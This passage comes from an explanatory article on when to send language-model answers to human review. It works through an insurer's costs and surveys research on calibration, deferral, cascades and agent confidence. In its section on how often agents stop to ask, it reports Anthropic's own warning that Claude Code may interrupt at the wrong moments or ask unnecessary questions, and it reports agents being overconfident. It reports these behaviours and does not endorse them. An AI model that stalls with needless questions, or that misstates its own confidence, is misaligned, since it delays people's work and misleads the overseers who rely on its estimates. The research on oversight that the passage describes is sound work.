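The insurer can apply the threshold of 0.875 to the scores from the section on priors, which combine the prior with agreement among samples. With the pooled prior, all answers with agreeing samples score 0.955 and go out, while those with disagreeing samples score 0.474 and go to a handler. With separate priors, only routine answers with agreeing samples pass, because they score 0.978 and the other three groups score 0.658 or less.

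| | Pooled prior | Separate priors |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sent out unread | 886 | 821.7 |
| Answers reviewed | 114 | 178.3 |
| Errors that reach customers | 40 | 18 |
| Cost of reviews | 570 euros | 891.50 euros |
| Cost of errors | 1,600 euros | 720 euros |
| Total | 2,170 euros | 1,611.50 euros |

(The counts are daily averages, so they need not be whole numbers, and the totals assume that reviewers catch every error.)

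The whole difference of 558.50 euros comes from the about 64 unusual answers with agreeing samples. Reviewing them costs 321.50 euros and prevents 22 errors that would have cost 880 euros.

Without scores for individual answers, reviewing every unusual answer costs 2,300 euros. Using the agreement check alone saves only 130 euros of that, while combining it with the kind of question saves 688.50 euros. Even drawing ten samples for every question, at roughly 40 euros a day, would be worth the cost.

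If reviewers catch only 70% of errors, the threshold drops to 0.821. This changes no decisions, because no answer scores between 0.821 and 0.875. But reviewers then miss about 25 of the 82 errors in the answers they check, which raises the total cost with separate priors to 2,595.50 euros.

### A hundred reviews a day and errors of unequal cost

So far the insurer could review as many answers as it liked, and every error cost the same. Suppose instead that the handlers have time for only 100 reviews a day, and that 20% of questions of every kind concern large claims, where an error costs 120 euros. The rest concern small claims, where an error costs 20 euros. The average cost of an error is still 40 euros.

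The threshold depends on the cost of an error, so it is 0.958 for large claims and 0.75 for small ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* similarly notes that a wrong date in a document may matter little in a search index but a great deal when it sets a filing deadline. The two thresholds still select the same 178 answers, 78 more than the handlers can read. The insurer should therefore rank the answers by expected loss, (1 − s) × cost of an error, and review from the top.

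| Claim | Kind of question and samples | Score | Expected loss | Answers a day | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Unusual, disagree | 0.076 | 110.9 euros | 7 | 7 |
| Large | Routine, disagree | 0.655 | 41.4 euros | 16 | 16 |
| Large | Unusual, agree | 0.658 | 41.1 euros | 13 | 13 |
| Small | Unusual, disagree | 0.076 | 18.5 euros | 29 | 29 |
| Small | Routine, disagree | 0.655 | 6.9 euros | 63 | 35 |
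| Small | Unusual, agree | 0.658 | 6.8 euros | 51 | 0 |
| Large | Routine, agree | 0.978 | 2.6 euros | 164 | 0 |
| Small | Routine, agree | 0.978 | 0.4 euros | 657 | 0 |

Ranking answers by expected loss costs about 1,760 euros a day, while reviewing the 100 answers with the lowest scores would cost about 2,290 euros. Both methods catch about 55 errors, but ranking by expected loss catches the expensive ones. If reviewers could check all 178 answers, the total would again be 1,611.50 euros, so the shortage of reviewers costs the insurer only about 150 euros a day.

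An insurer can't rank a whole day's answers if customers are waiting for replies. It can instead use the table to set a cut-off in advance, and send an answer to a handler when its expected loss is above about 6.90 euros. The cut-off should rise when the queue is long. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies language models backed by busy experts, makes the cost of escalation depend on the state of the queue, because each new case delays the others.

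Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, add a further factor, which is how easily a reviewer can repair the error. They rank answers by

(risk of error × repairability × impact) / cost of the review

A test of this ranking used 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong in controlled ways, such as changing a number or overstating a finding. When only 20% of the answers could be reviewed, this ranking and a ranking by risk alone both left about 60% of the errors unreviewed, close to the minimum possible. But the new ranking selected about 102 errors that could be corrected from the evidence, while ranking by risk alone selected 43.

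I would be wary of copying this. In the run that Park and colleagues broke down by type of error, their ranking left every overstated finding unreviewed, and it left more severe errors overall than ranking by risk did. Their measure also doesn't count the benefit of stopping a wrong answer that nobody can fix. A claims handler can always hold a letter back, so the insurer has little reason to rank hard-to-repair errors last. The test involved no human reviewers.

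### A learned score for content moderation

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, put a learned score and a cost-based threshold together for content moderation, where a model decides whether a text or video breaks a rule. The model replies with one digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the rule itself is unclear. Their score uses three kinds of signal from that reply:

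- The token probabilities of the possible digits, including the largest probability, the gap between the top two and the entropy.
- The model's stated confidence, both as a number and as one of five levels.
- Whether the model replied with 2 or 3.

A ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small, combines these signals, and a recalibration step follows. Training used about 800 labelled answers for videos and 3,500 for texts.

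On texts, the learned score had a higher ROC-AUC than the best single token-probability signal for all seven models tested. The gain was large for GPT-4o-mini (from 0.84 to 0.93) and negligible for GPT-4o. On videos, the learned score did better for only three of nine models.

Replies 2 and 3 could also help decide where a case goes. Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases with unclear evidence to senior reviewers, and using cases with an unclear rule to revise the rules or retrain the model. An insurer could similarly ask the customer for a missing photograph, but ask whoever writes the policies whether a half-let house counts as occupied. Bachar and colleagues did not test this routing, but they found that removing the two replies from the score raised costs, most visibly for two Gemini models.

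Their cost formula, however, seems to count each avoided error twice. With E for the cost of an error and R for the cost of a review, it is:

cost = E × (wrong answers used) + (R − E) × (wrong answers reviewed) + R × (right answers reviewed)

The first term already excludes the error cost E of each wrong answer sent to review, and the second term subtracts it a second time. The standard cost is E × (wrong answers used) + R × (all answers reviewed).

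The mistake raises the threshold. For an answer with score s, the formula sets the cost of using it at (1 − s) × E and the cost of reviewing it at R − (1 − s) × E, so using it costs less when s > 1 − R/(2E). At the paper's cost ratio, R/E = 0.64, the threshold is 0.68, while the standard rule gives 0.36. Bachar and colleagues chose their thresholds by searching between 0.35 and 0.70 for the lowest cost under their formula, and usually got values near 0.5.

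It also inflates the savings. For GPT-4o-mini on texts, they report that the cost falls from 127 dollars without review to 38 dollars with the learned score, a saving of 70%. Their other results imply that 150 of the 900 test answers were wrong, and that the system sent 148 answers to review, 105 of them wrong. The 45 remaining errors and 148 reviews cost 45 + 0.64 × 148 = 140 times the cost of one error. Reviewing nothing costs 150 times as much as one error, so the saving is about 7%, although a threshold chosen with the standard formula might do better. (The dollar figures need caution anyway. In a check of different cost ratios, the reported cost for this model falls and then rises as reviews become more expensive, though the formula can only rise.)

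The learned score is still much better than the gap between the top two probabilities, which sent 331 answers to review to catch 117 errors. At a ratio of 0.64, using the gap costs 245, compared with 150 for no review. At the insurer's ratio of 0.125, the learned score would cost 64, the gap 74 and no review 150, so even a mediocre score is worth using when reviews cost much less than errors.

### Promising an error rate

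If an organisation can't put a price on an error, or a contract or regulator sets a limit, it can choose a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a promised value. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a score's ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones does not by itself guarantee that the error rate will stay below that value.

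The simplest guarantee uses the binomial distribution. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.05 and n = 59, that chance is 0.0485. So if the insurer labels 59 accepted answers and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 5%. To support the same claim, it needs 93 answers if it finds one error and 124 if it finds two. Showing that the rate is under 0.1% takes about 2,995 answers without an error.

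These counts assume that the insurer fixed the threshold beforehand. If it tries 50 thresholds on the same labels and keeps the best, one may pass by luck. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, avoids this with a fixed order of tests:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
2. Start with the highest one and compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate of the answers it accepts.
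3. If the bound is below the promised rate, move to the next lower threshold.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

The choice of bound greatly affects how many accepted answers are needed. Hoeffding's bound, one of those Kotte tests, assumes nothing about how much the errors vary. It would need 738 accepted answers without an error to support the same promise that the exact binomial bound supports with 59.

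*Conformal risk control* makes a slightly different promise, about an average and not with a stated confidence. It needs a loss that can only fall as the threshold rises. For the insurer, the loss can be 1 if a wrong answer goes out unread and 0 otherwise. With n labelled answers, the insurer picks the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers that would go out + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ promised rate

Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next, unseen answer as an error. With 1,000 labelled answers in the usual proportions and a promised error rate of 2%, sending out only routine answers whose samples agree gives 19/1,001 = 0.019, which passes, but including unusual answers whose samples agree raises this to 41/1,001 = 0.041, which fails.

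That 2% is a share of all questions, including those that go to a handler. If a system accepted only a fifth of its answers, a 2% error rate over all questions would allow 10% of the accepted answers to be wrong. Raising the threshold can increase or decrease the error rate among accepted answers, which is why *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) treats controlling that rate as a separate problem from standard conformal risk control.

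*Conformal abstention* applies the same idea to a model that can decline to answer. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) add an option to abstain and never count abstaining as an error, so that a safe output always exists. A system that always abstains would meet any promised error rate, so the insurer should also ask what share of questions the system answers.

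Kotte gives a minimum for that share. If a fraction μ of all answers is wrong and the promised error rate among accepted answers is α, any method has to withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all answers. For the insurer, with 10% errors and a promise of 5%, the minimum is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, which is 53 answers a day. Only a perfect score could reach it. In the hard winter, with 20% errors, the minimum is 158 a day. Kotte also tested open models on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. The best of three bounds could certify only 80 of them at strict targets, mostly because the models were wrong too often.

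All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the labelled ones. Conformal methods need the labelled and future cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases, and the error rate exceeded the guaranteed limit in 14. The same score can also correspond to different error rates on different material. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), when a judge model's confidence was at least 0.9, its verdicts were wrong 2.1% of the time on one benchmark and 6.5% on another.

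The binomial counts are also valid only if the answers are independent. Fifty-nine answers about the same storm are much weaker evidence than 59 about unrelated events. Making separate promises for several groups also requires more labels. To be 95% confident that five promises all hold, the insurer can test each at 99% confidence, which takes 90 error-free answers per group instead of 59.

An overall error guarantee can hold even when the error rate in one group is high, just as scores can be calibrated overall but not within a group. With the pooled prior, the overall error rate stays under the guaranteed 5%, although about a third of the unusual answers sent out are wrong. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns of this and notes that more labels won't fix it, because the guarantee covers only the average.

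Better scores don't solve this problem either. Even with separate priors and plenty of labels, an insurer that accepted as many answers as the 5% promise allowed would lower its threshold to 0.658 and send out those unusual answers, because the routine ones keep the average error rate low. It would be back at 2,170 euros a day. An insurer that knows its costs should use them to set the threshold and treat the promise only as an additional limit.

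### Asking whether the person would do better

The cost rule compares the model with a reviewer who is equally good at everything. *Learning to defer*, a line of research that began with papers by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, asks instead who would do better on this particular question. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the condition for asking an expert, which is that the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee. For the insurer:

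(P(person right) − P(model right)) × 40 > cost of asking

Suppose the model has a 0.45 chance of being right about the burst pipe in the half-let house, and a claims handler working from the same policy wording has a 0.60 chance. Asking the handler gains 0.15 × 40 = 6 euros and costs 5. If the handler's chance were 0.55, the gain would be 4 euros and the insurer would lose money by asking, even though the score is far below the 0.875 threshold. Asking a coverage lawyer who charges 15 euros and is right 95% of the time gains 20 euros, a net benefit of 5 euros, compared with 1 euro for the handler with a 0.60 chance.

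To apply this, the insurer needs records of how often people are right on each kind of question, and it usually has fewer of these than records of the model's answers. People's accuracy also changes over time, but Mou and Wynn (2026) note in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most earlier work assumes it is fixed and ignores fatigue. Their method takes an expert's recent results into account, and it made better decisions about when to defer in their tests on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech.

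It may be better to ask a person for the information the model lacks than to hand over the whole question. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a case where a model sees a patient's vital signs and a doctor can find out the medical history. Neither is enough to predict the outcome alone, but a model that receives both predicts it perfectly. Similarly, a claims handler could phone the customer to ask whether anyone was heating the empty house, and give the reply to the assistant.

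### Trying a stronger model first

An alternative to sending a doubtful answer to a person is a *cascade*, in which a cheap model answers first and passes the question to a more expensive one if its confidence is below a threshold. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested when this is worth the cost, using eight models, five benchmarks and nine confidence scores. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard used half of the questions to search for the best models and thresholds, and the other half to measure their accuracy.

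Cascades of two models were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models gave no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and added at most 0.43 points in the others.

The explanation is relevant to human review too. Escalation helps only if the first answer is wrong and the second is right. Bouchard shows that, in a two-model cascade, the accuracy gained over escalating at random, averaged over all escalation rates, is:

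a₁(1 − a₁)(AUC₁ − 0.5) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUC₂ − 0.5)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies. AUC₁ measures how well the first model's score predicts whether the first model is right, and AUC₂ measures how well that same score predicts whether the second model is right. A high AUC₂ is bad because the questions passed on are then the ones the second model also gets wrong.

With accuracies of 90% and 95% and an AUC₁ of 0.87, the average gain is 2.9 points if AUC₂ is 0.60 but only 1.6 points if AUC₂ is also 0.87. A score that mostly detects hard questions can therefore do very well in a test on the first model and still be a poor guide to which answers to escalate.

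Bouchard checked this with simulated scores that had a ROC-AUC of 0.9. When the scores reflected only whether the current model was right, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks. When the scores also reflected difficulty that all the models shared, that gain disappeared, and the gain from a second model shrank but remained positive.

The threshold also depends on prices. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found that a cascade's cost advantage can disappear if the two models' prices are within a factor of three. Human review is far more expensive than automation. Sending every item with a confidence below 0.9 to a human annotator cost between 31 and 625 dollars per 1,000 items, depending on the annotator's rate, compared with less than 3 cents for full automation.

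If a stronger model costs the insurer 2 cents per question, it pays for itself by avoiding one 5-euro review for every 250 questions it receives. The insurer should set that model's prior from labelled answers to those questions. They are harder than average, so the model's accuracy over all questions would overstate how often it is right on them.

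## Long answers and agents: scoring parts, steps and decisions to hand over

A long answer is often partly right, so a single score describes it poorly. Suppose the insurer's assistant writes a letter with 20 statements about a customer's cover, each with a 98% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the whole letter has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of being right. That is below the insurer's threshold of 0.875, so a handler has to read the whole letter, although it contains only 0.4 errors on average. If the insurer instead used the average of the 20 scores, 0.98, it would send the letter out unread, even though one such letter in three contains an error.

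Suppose another letter has 18 statements with a 99.5% chance of being right and two with an 85% chance. The average is again 0.98 and the product is 0.66, so neither number distinguishes this letter from the first. But the handler needs to check only the two doubtful statements. Once those are right, the chance that the whole letter is right rises to 0.995¹⁸, or 91%, so the letter can go out.

### Splitting, scoring and flagging

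Researchers call each checkable statement a claim (which has nothing to do with an insurance claim). Claim-level scoring has four steps:

1. Split the answer. A model rewrites it as short statements that make sense on their own, so "It pays up to 5,000 euros for this" becomes "The household policy pays up to 5,000 euros for a burst pipe."
2. Score each statement, using any of the signals that work for short answers.
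3. Recalibrate the scores on labelled statements, and combine them if the whole answer needs a score. The average estimates the share of statements that are right. The lowest score is an upper limit on the chance that all of them are right.
4. Remove, weaken or flag the statements with low scores.

One way to score a statement is to sample more answers and see whether they support it. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared ways of doing this on biographies written by five models. Measuring whether the other samples implied the statement gave an ECE of 0.10 to 0.15. Measuring only whether they didn't contradict it gave 0.16 to 0.61, probably because a biography can leave out a detail without contradicting it.

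Removing doubtful statements can leave most of an answer intact. In a test with GPT-5.4 on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) dropped 882 of 11,705 statements, and 98.8% of the rest had support. A system can also weaken a doubtful statement, for example by replacing "up to 5,000 euros" with "up to a limit", or send it to a person. These options all depend on splitting the answer into statements and estimating the support for each, and either step can go wrong. A letter can also mislead by leaving out an exclusion, and scoring the statements it contains won't detect the omission.

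In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model reasons about the question, lists the statements it could make with a confidence for each, and only then writes the answer from that list.

### Better calibration, worse ranking

Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, tested the whole procedure. GPT-4o-mini split each answer into statements of at most 15 words. The score for a statement was

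α × (share of sampled answers that contain it) + (1 − α) × (score from a separate check)

If 8 of 10 samples contain a statement, the check gives it 0.65, and α is 0.7, then the score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.755. α was chosen separately for each model where tuning data was available, and temperature or Platt scaling was then applied. The procedure needs about six model calls per answer instead of one.

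The table compares it with the simplest baseline on TriviaQA. The baseline is the average token probability of the answer, except for DeepSeek-R1, where it is the model's stated confidence.

| Model | ECE: baseline | ECE: claim-level | Brier: baseline | Brier: claim-level | ROC-AUC: baseline | ROC-AUC: claim-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.006 | 0.163 | 0.208 | 0.765 | 0.623 |
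| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.310 | 0.126 | 0.508 | 0.198 | 0.547 | 0.621 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.594 | 0.618 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.200 | 0.286 | 0.357 | 0.532 | 0.549 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.044 | 0.123 | 0.265 | 0.358 | 0.621 | 0.619 |

Abbasli and colleagues write that their method lowers every model's ECE relative to the uncalibrated baseline, but in their figures it rises for Llama and Mistral. With their method, GPT-4o has the best ECE in the table, but its Brier score and ROC-AUC are worse than the baseline's. An insurer that wants to find wrong answers would do better to recalibrate GPT-4o's plain token probabilities.

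On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the claim-level ECE for GPT-4o was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for temperature scaling. The paper plausibly attributes the higher ECE to GPT-4o confidently repeating the misconceptions, but it also reports an error rate of only 0.2%, averaged over all levels of coverage. If that figure is right, the graders marked almost every answer correct, and the confidence scores were too low rather than too high.

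These results are not strong evidence against splitting long answers. The TriviaQA answers averaged only three to five statements, so a method for finding the bad sentence in a long letter could not help much. Given these results, though, the insurer should test claim-level scores on its own letters before paying for the extra calls.

### When errors come together

The 67% for the first letter assumed independent errors, but statements in one letter often rest on the same source. If all 20 depend on one policy document and are wrong only when that document is out of date, the whole letter is right 98% of the time. If no two errors ever occur in the same letter, 20 × 2% = 40% of letters contain an error and only 60% are right. The statement scores therefore show only that the letter's probability of being right is between 60% and 98%, a range that includes the insurer's threshold. A cautious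 insurer can use the lower end, 1 minus the sum of the error probabilities, because the true probability is never below it, however the errors are related.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the exact formula for two statements or steps with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ:

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

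With two probabilities of 0.9, the result is 0.81 if ρ is 0, 0.855 if ρ is 0.5, and 0.90 if ρ is 1. Their example is a task with two steps that both succeed when the same coin lands heads. A score of 0.5 for each step is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step needs tails instead, the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

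Overconfidence in the individual scores distorts the combined score more than correlation between errors does. If each of the 20 statements scores 0.98 but is right only 95% of the time, the product is 0.67, while the true chance that all 20 are right is 0.36. An error of 3 points per statement has become one of 31 points. Lin and colleagues saw this in chains of four unrelated questions, where the ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product. In the one condition with a measurable correlation between errors, overconfidence in the single answers accounted for 0.47 of the gap and correlation for about 0.05. Fitting a function of the same four scores to labelled chains removed most of the error. The insurer could do the same by labelling whole letters and recalibrating the combined score.

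Correlation matters more when each step builds on the last. Lin and colleagues also ran an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, a simulated household where it had up to 50 steps to finish a task. They counted a step as right if it did not take the agent further from the goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives 49%, but 62% of runs had no wrong step by then. After 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. Correlation made the product too low here. Overconfidence makes it too high, so two large errors can cancel and leave a product that looks right.

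### How an agent's confidence changes during a task

A developer can ask for the chance that the whole task will succeed instead of combining scores for single steps. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this with 100 programming tasks that typically required changes to several files. One copy of a model did the work, and another estimated the chance of success at several points during the work and after reviewing the finished code.

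| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate at 25% of steps | At 50% | At 75% | After finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence falls during the work and is high again once there is finished code to review. Average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within 5 points throughout, so a rule that called a person whenever confidence dropped would interrupt good and bad runs about equally often.

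The models also estimated their chances before starting, when they could read the existing code but not run it. These estimates ranked tasks slightly better than the final reviews did (ROC-AUCs of 0.53 to 0.64, compared with 0.51 to 0.58), though with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code anchors the reviewer, which fits one case where the estimate rose from 45% to 82% after the model saw a patch that then failed. Asking several models doesn't protect against these errors either, since all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks before starting, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

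Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about twice the cost. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new prompt lowered confidence equally for good and bad code, so it did not help tell them apart. Platt scaling of that model's ordinary estimates reached an ECE of 0.01. For the other two models, confidence fell more for bad code, though again the difference could be due to chance.

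Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence grew towards the end of long runs. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates were 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Llama 3.1 8B's were 30 points too high at first and 83 at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates drifted similarly on questions that took up to six steps, from 25 to 61 points too high, but the 61-point figure comes from only 13 estimates.

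This is consistent with the falling confidence of the programming agents, because a checkpoint at 75% of the work includes every run, while step 45 includes only runs that are still unfinished, most of which fail. The easiest kind of household task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 and succeeded 14% of the time. The agents' estimates did not fall enough to reflect this difference.

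For Qwen and Llama, a step counter was a better guide than the model's stated chance of success. The step counter had a ROC-AUC of 0.76 on Qwen's runs, compared with 0.53 for the stated chance. On Llama's runs, the figures were 0.77 and 0.29, so Llama's stated chance of success tended to be higher in runs that failed. On the shorter task with Gemini, the step counter was useless and the stated chance did better. A developer should therefore compare any agent's confidence with the step count before relying on it.

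Recalibration should also use the step number. On the short question task, an older Qwen model's estimates were underconfident at early steps and overconfident at later ones, which their overall ECE of 0.125 did not show. A single isotonic curve for all steps lowered the ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Adding the step number to Platt scaling, like the extra term for unusual questions, would let the correction change over the run.

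### Calibrating a whole run

A developer with access to token probabilities can use them to score the record of a run instead of asking the agent how confident it is. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) compute 48 numbers from the token probabilities and combine them with logistic regression. The numbers measure how confidence changes between steps, how much it fluctuates within a step, its level at the start and end, and the length of the run. The method is simple enough to work with 100 to 400 labelled runs, and with that much data it beat neural networks that tended to overfit.

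On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the ROC-AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.59 for stated confidence and 0.65 for the average token probability over the run. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was 0.64, barely above the 0.63 for the last step's token probability. The ECE on that exam was 0.03, against 0.44 for the last step's score, but this comparison is unfair because Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the last step's score with temperature scaling. That method can't move a score from above 0.50 to below it, and the agents got most of those questions wrong. Platt scaling would probably have removed much of the difference.

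Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead trained a small agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to give better estimates. The agent attempted each ALFWorld task six times. At every step it estimated the chance that the attempt would succeed, and the reward penalized the squared gap between that estimate and the outcome. Four versions of this reward lowered the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12.

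Most of that gain came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts run longer. Training lowered the agent's average confidence from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Always stating 0.057 would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054. Training also improved ranking early in a task, raising the ROC-AUC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

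Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and found no detectable improvement. The agent had learned which tasks it tends to fail, but not how to tell a good attempt from a bad one. (In a second environment, TextWorld, there was some improvement in the first few steps.) An insurer could use such a score to keep some kinds of task away from the agent, but not to choose which of five attempts at a task to trust.

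### Checking before a step that can't be undone

If doubt during a run is a poor warning of errors, the insurer can decide in advance which steps a person must review. Suppose an agent settles small claims in eight steps, ending with the payment, and each step independently has a 98% chance of being right. The chance that all eight are right is then 85%. If a wrong payment costs 500 euros, paying without a check costs about 75 euros per claim on average. Having a handler review the case just before the payment costs 5 euros, while having one approve every step would cost 40. A review a day after the payment would find the same errors, but too late to prevent the loss.

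The score at that point should cover everything the payment depends on. An agent can be nearly certain that it is entering the right account number and still be paying a claim that the policy excludes. In Qwen3.5-9B's ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through on average, and the agent's stated confidence in that action averaged 0.86. The agent got back to an equally good position in 60% of those runs, but only 10% of them ended in success. A check triggered by low confidence would have missed most of those first errors.

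The risk of failure alone doesn't determine when to ask for help either. Lin and colleagues point out that two runs can be equally likely to fail even if help would rescue only one of them. A claim with a missing photograph can still succeed if someone asks the customer for it, and asking early avoids the work that would otherwise follow.

Steps that can't be undone seem to be rare, which keeps the number of such checks manageable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and classified 0.8% of them as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude made these classifications from limited context, so they are rough. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where undoing a change is usually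 easy. An agent that pays claims or writes to customers would have a higher share of irreversible actions.

### How often agents stop to ask

The same study covers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in about 500,000 sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reasons for stopping were:

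| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Anthropic takes the higher rate on complex tasks as a sign that the model has some awareness of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the rate. The data can't settle this, because they don't show how the work would have turned out without the question. They also come from the company that sells the product, and end in early 2026.

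### What eight models do when they can escalate

Researchers can test when a model hands over a decision by varying how likely the model is to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose proof supports the cost-based threshold, did this in *Act or Escalate?* with eight models and five tasks based on recorded human decisions. In four tasks, the models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. In the fifth, they had to say whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident.

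Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model made a prediction, usually with a hint such as "when the applicant has a credit score above 700, 91% of applications were approved". In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

The hints can be used to estimate each model's threshold for escalating. Suppose a model escalates 80% of cases when the hint implies 60% accuracy and 20% when it implies 90%. A straight line through those points reaches 50% escalation at 75% accuracy, which is the model's implied threshold. If the model escalates 30% of cases without the hint, the same line implies that it is acting as if it estimated its own accuracy at 85%.

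| Model | Implied threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy, so the model usually escalates regardless of the hint. Neither size nor model family predicts the threshold. Nobody had told the models what errors and reviews cost, so no threshold in the table is wrong in itself, but the differences between them would be expensive. If the insurer's assistant applied GPT-5-mini's 53% to the scores that use separate priors, it would escalate only the 36 or so unusual answers with disagreeing samples, and the day would cost about 2,860 euros instead of 1,611.50. GPT-5-nano's 91% would happen to select the same answers as the correct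 threshold of 87.5%. Escalating everything would cost 5,000 euros.

The models' implied estimates of their accuracy also varied, from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. They were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But in individual conditions its estimate ranged from 38 points too low (on loans) to 27 points too high (on Wikipedia comments).

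These beliefs are inferred, and the inference holds only if the model uses the same threshold with and without the hint. Some models also escalated more often at certain higher accuracies, which a straight line can't capture. In the car task, models escalated at least 68% of cases with or without a hint, so something other than expected accuracy must have influenced them.

### Stating costs, reasoning and fine-tuning

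DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. They counted how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating, with and without more reasoning.

| Model | Neither | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
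| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen3.5-9B the costs helped only when it also reasoned before deciding. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but led it to escalate less, and these effects roughly cancelled out. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, possibly because it does some reasoning even at its lowest setting. With both changes, GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

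Fine-tuning did much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. With an accuracy of 70% and a ratio of 4, the result is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the model should escalate. The trained model made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases, including on the film task, which it was not trained on.

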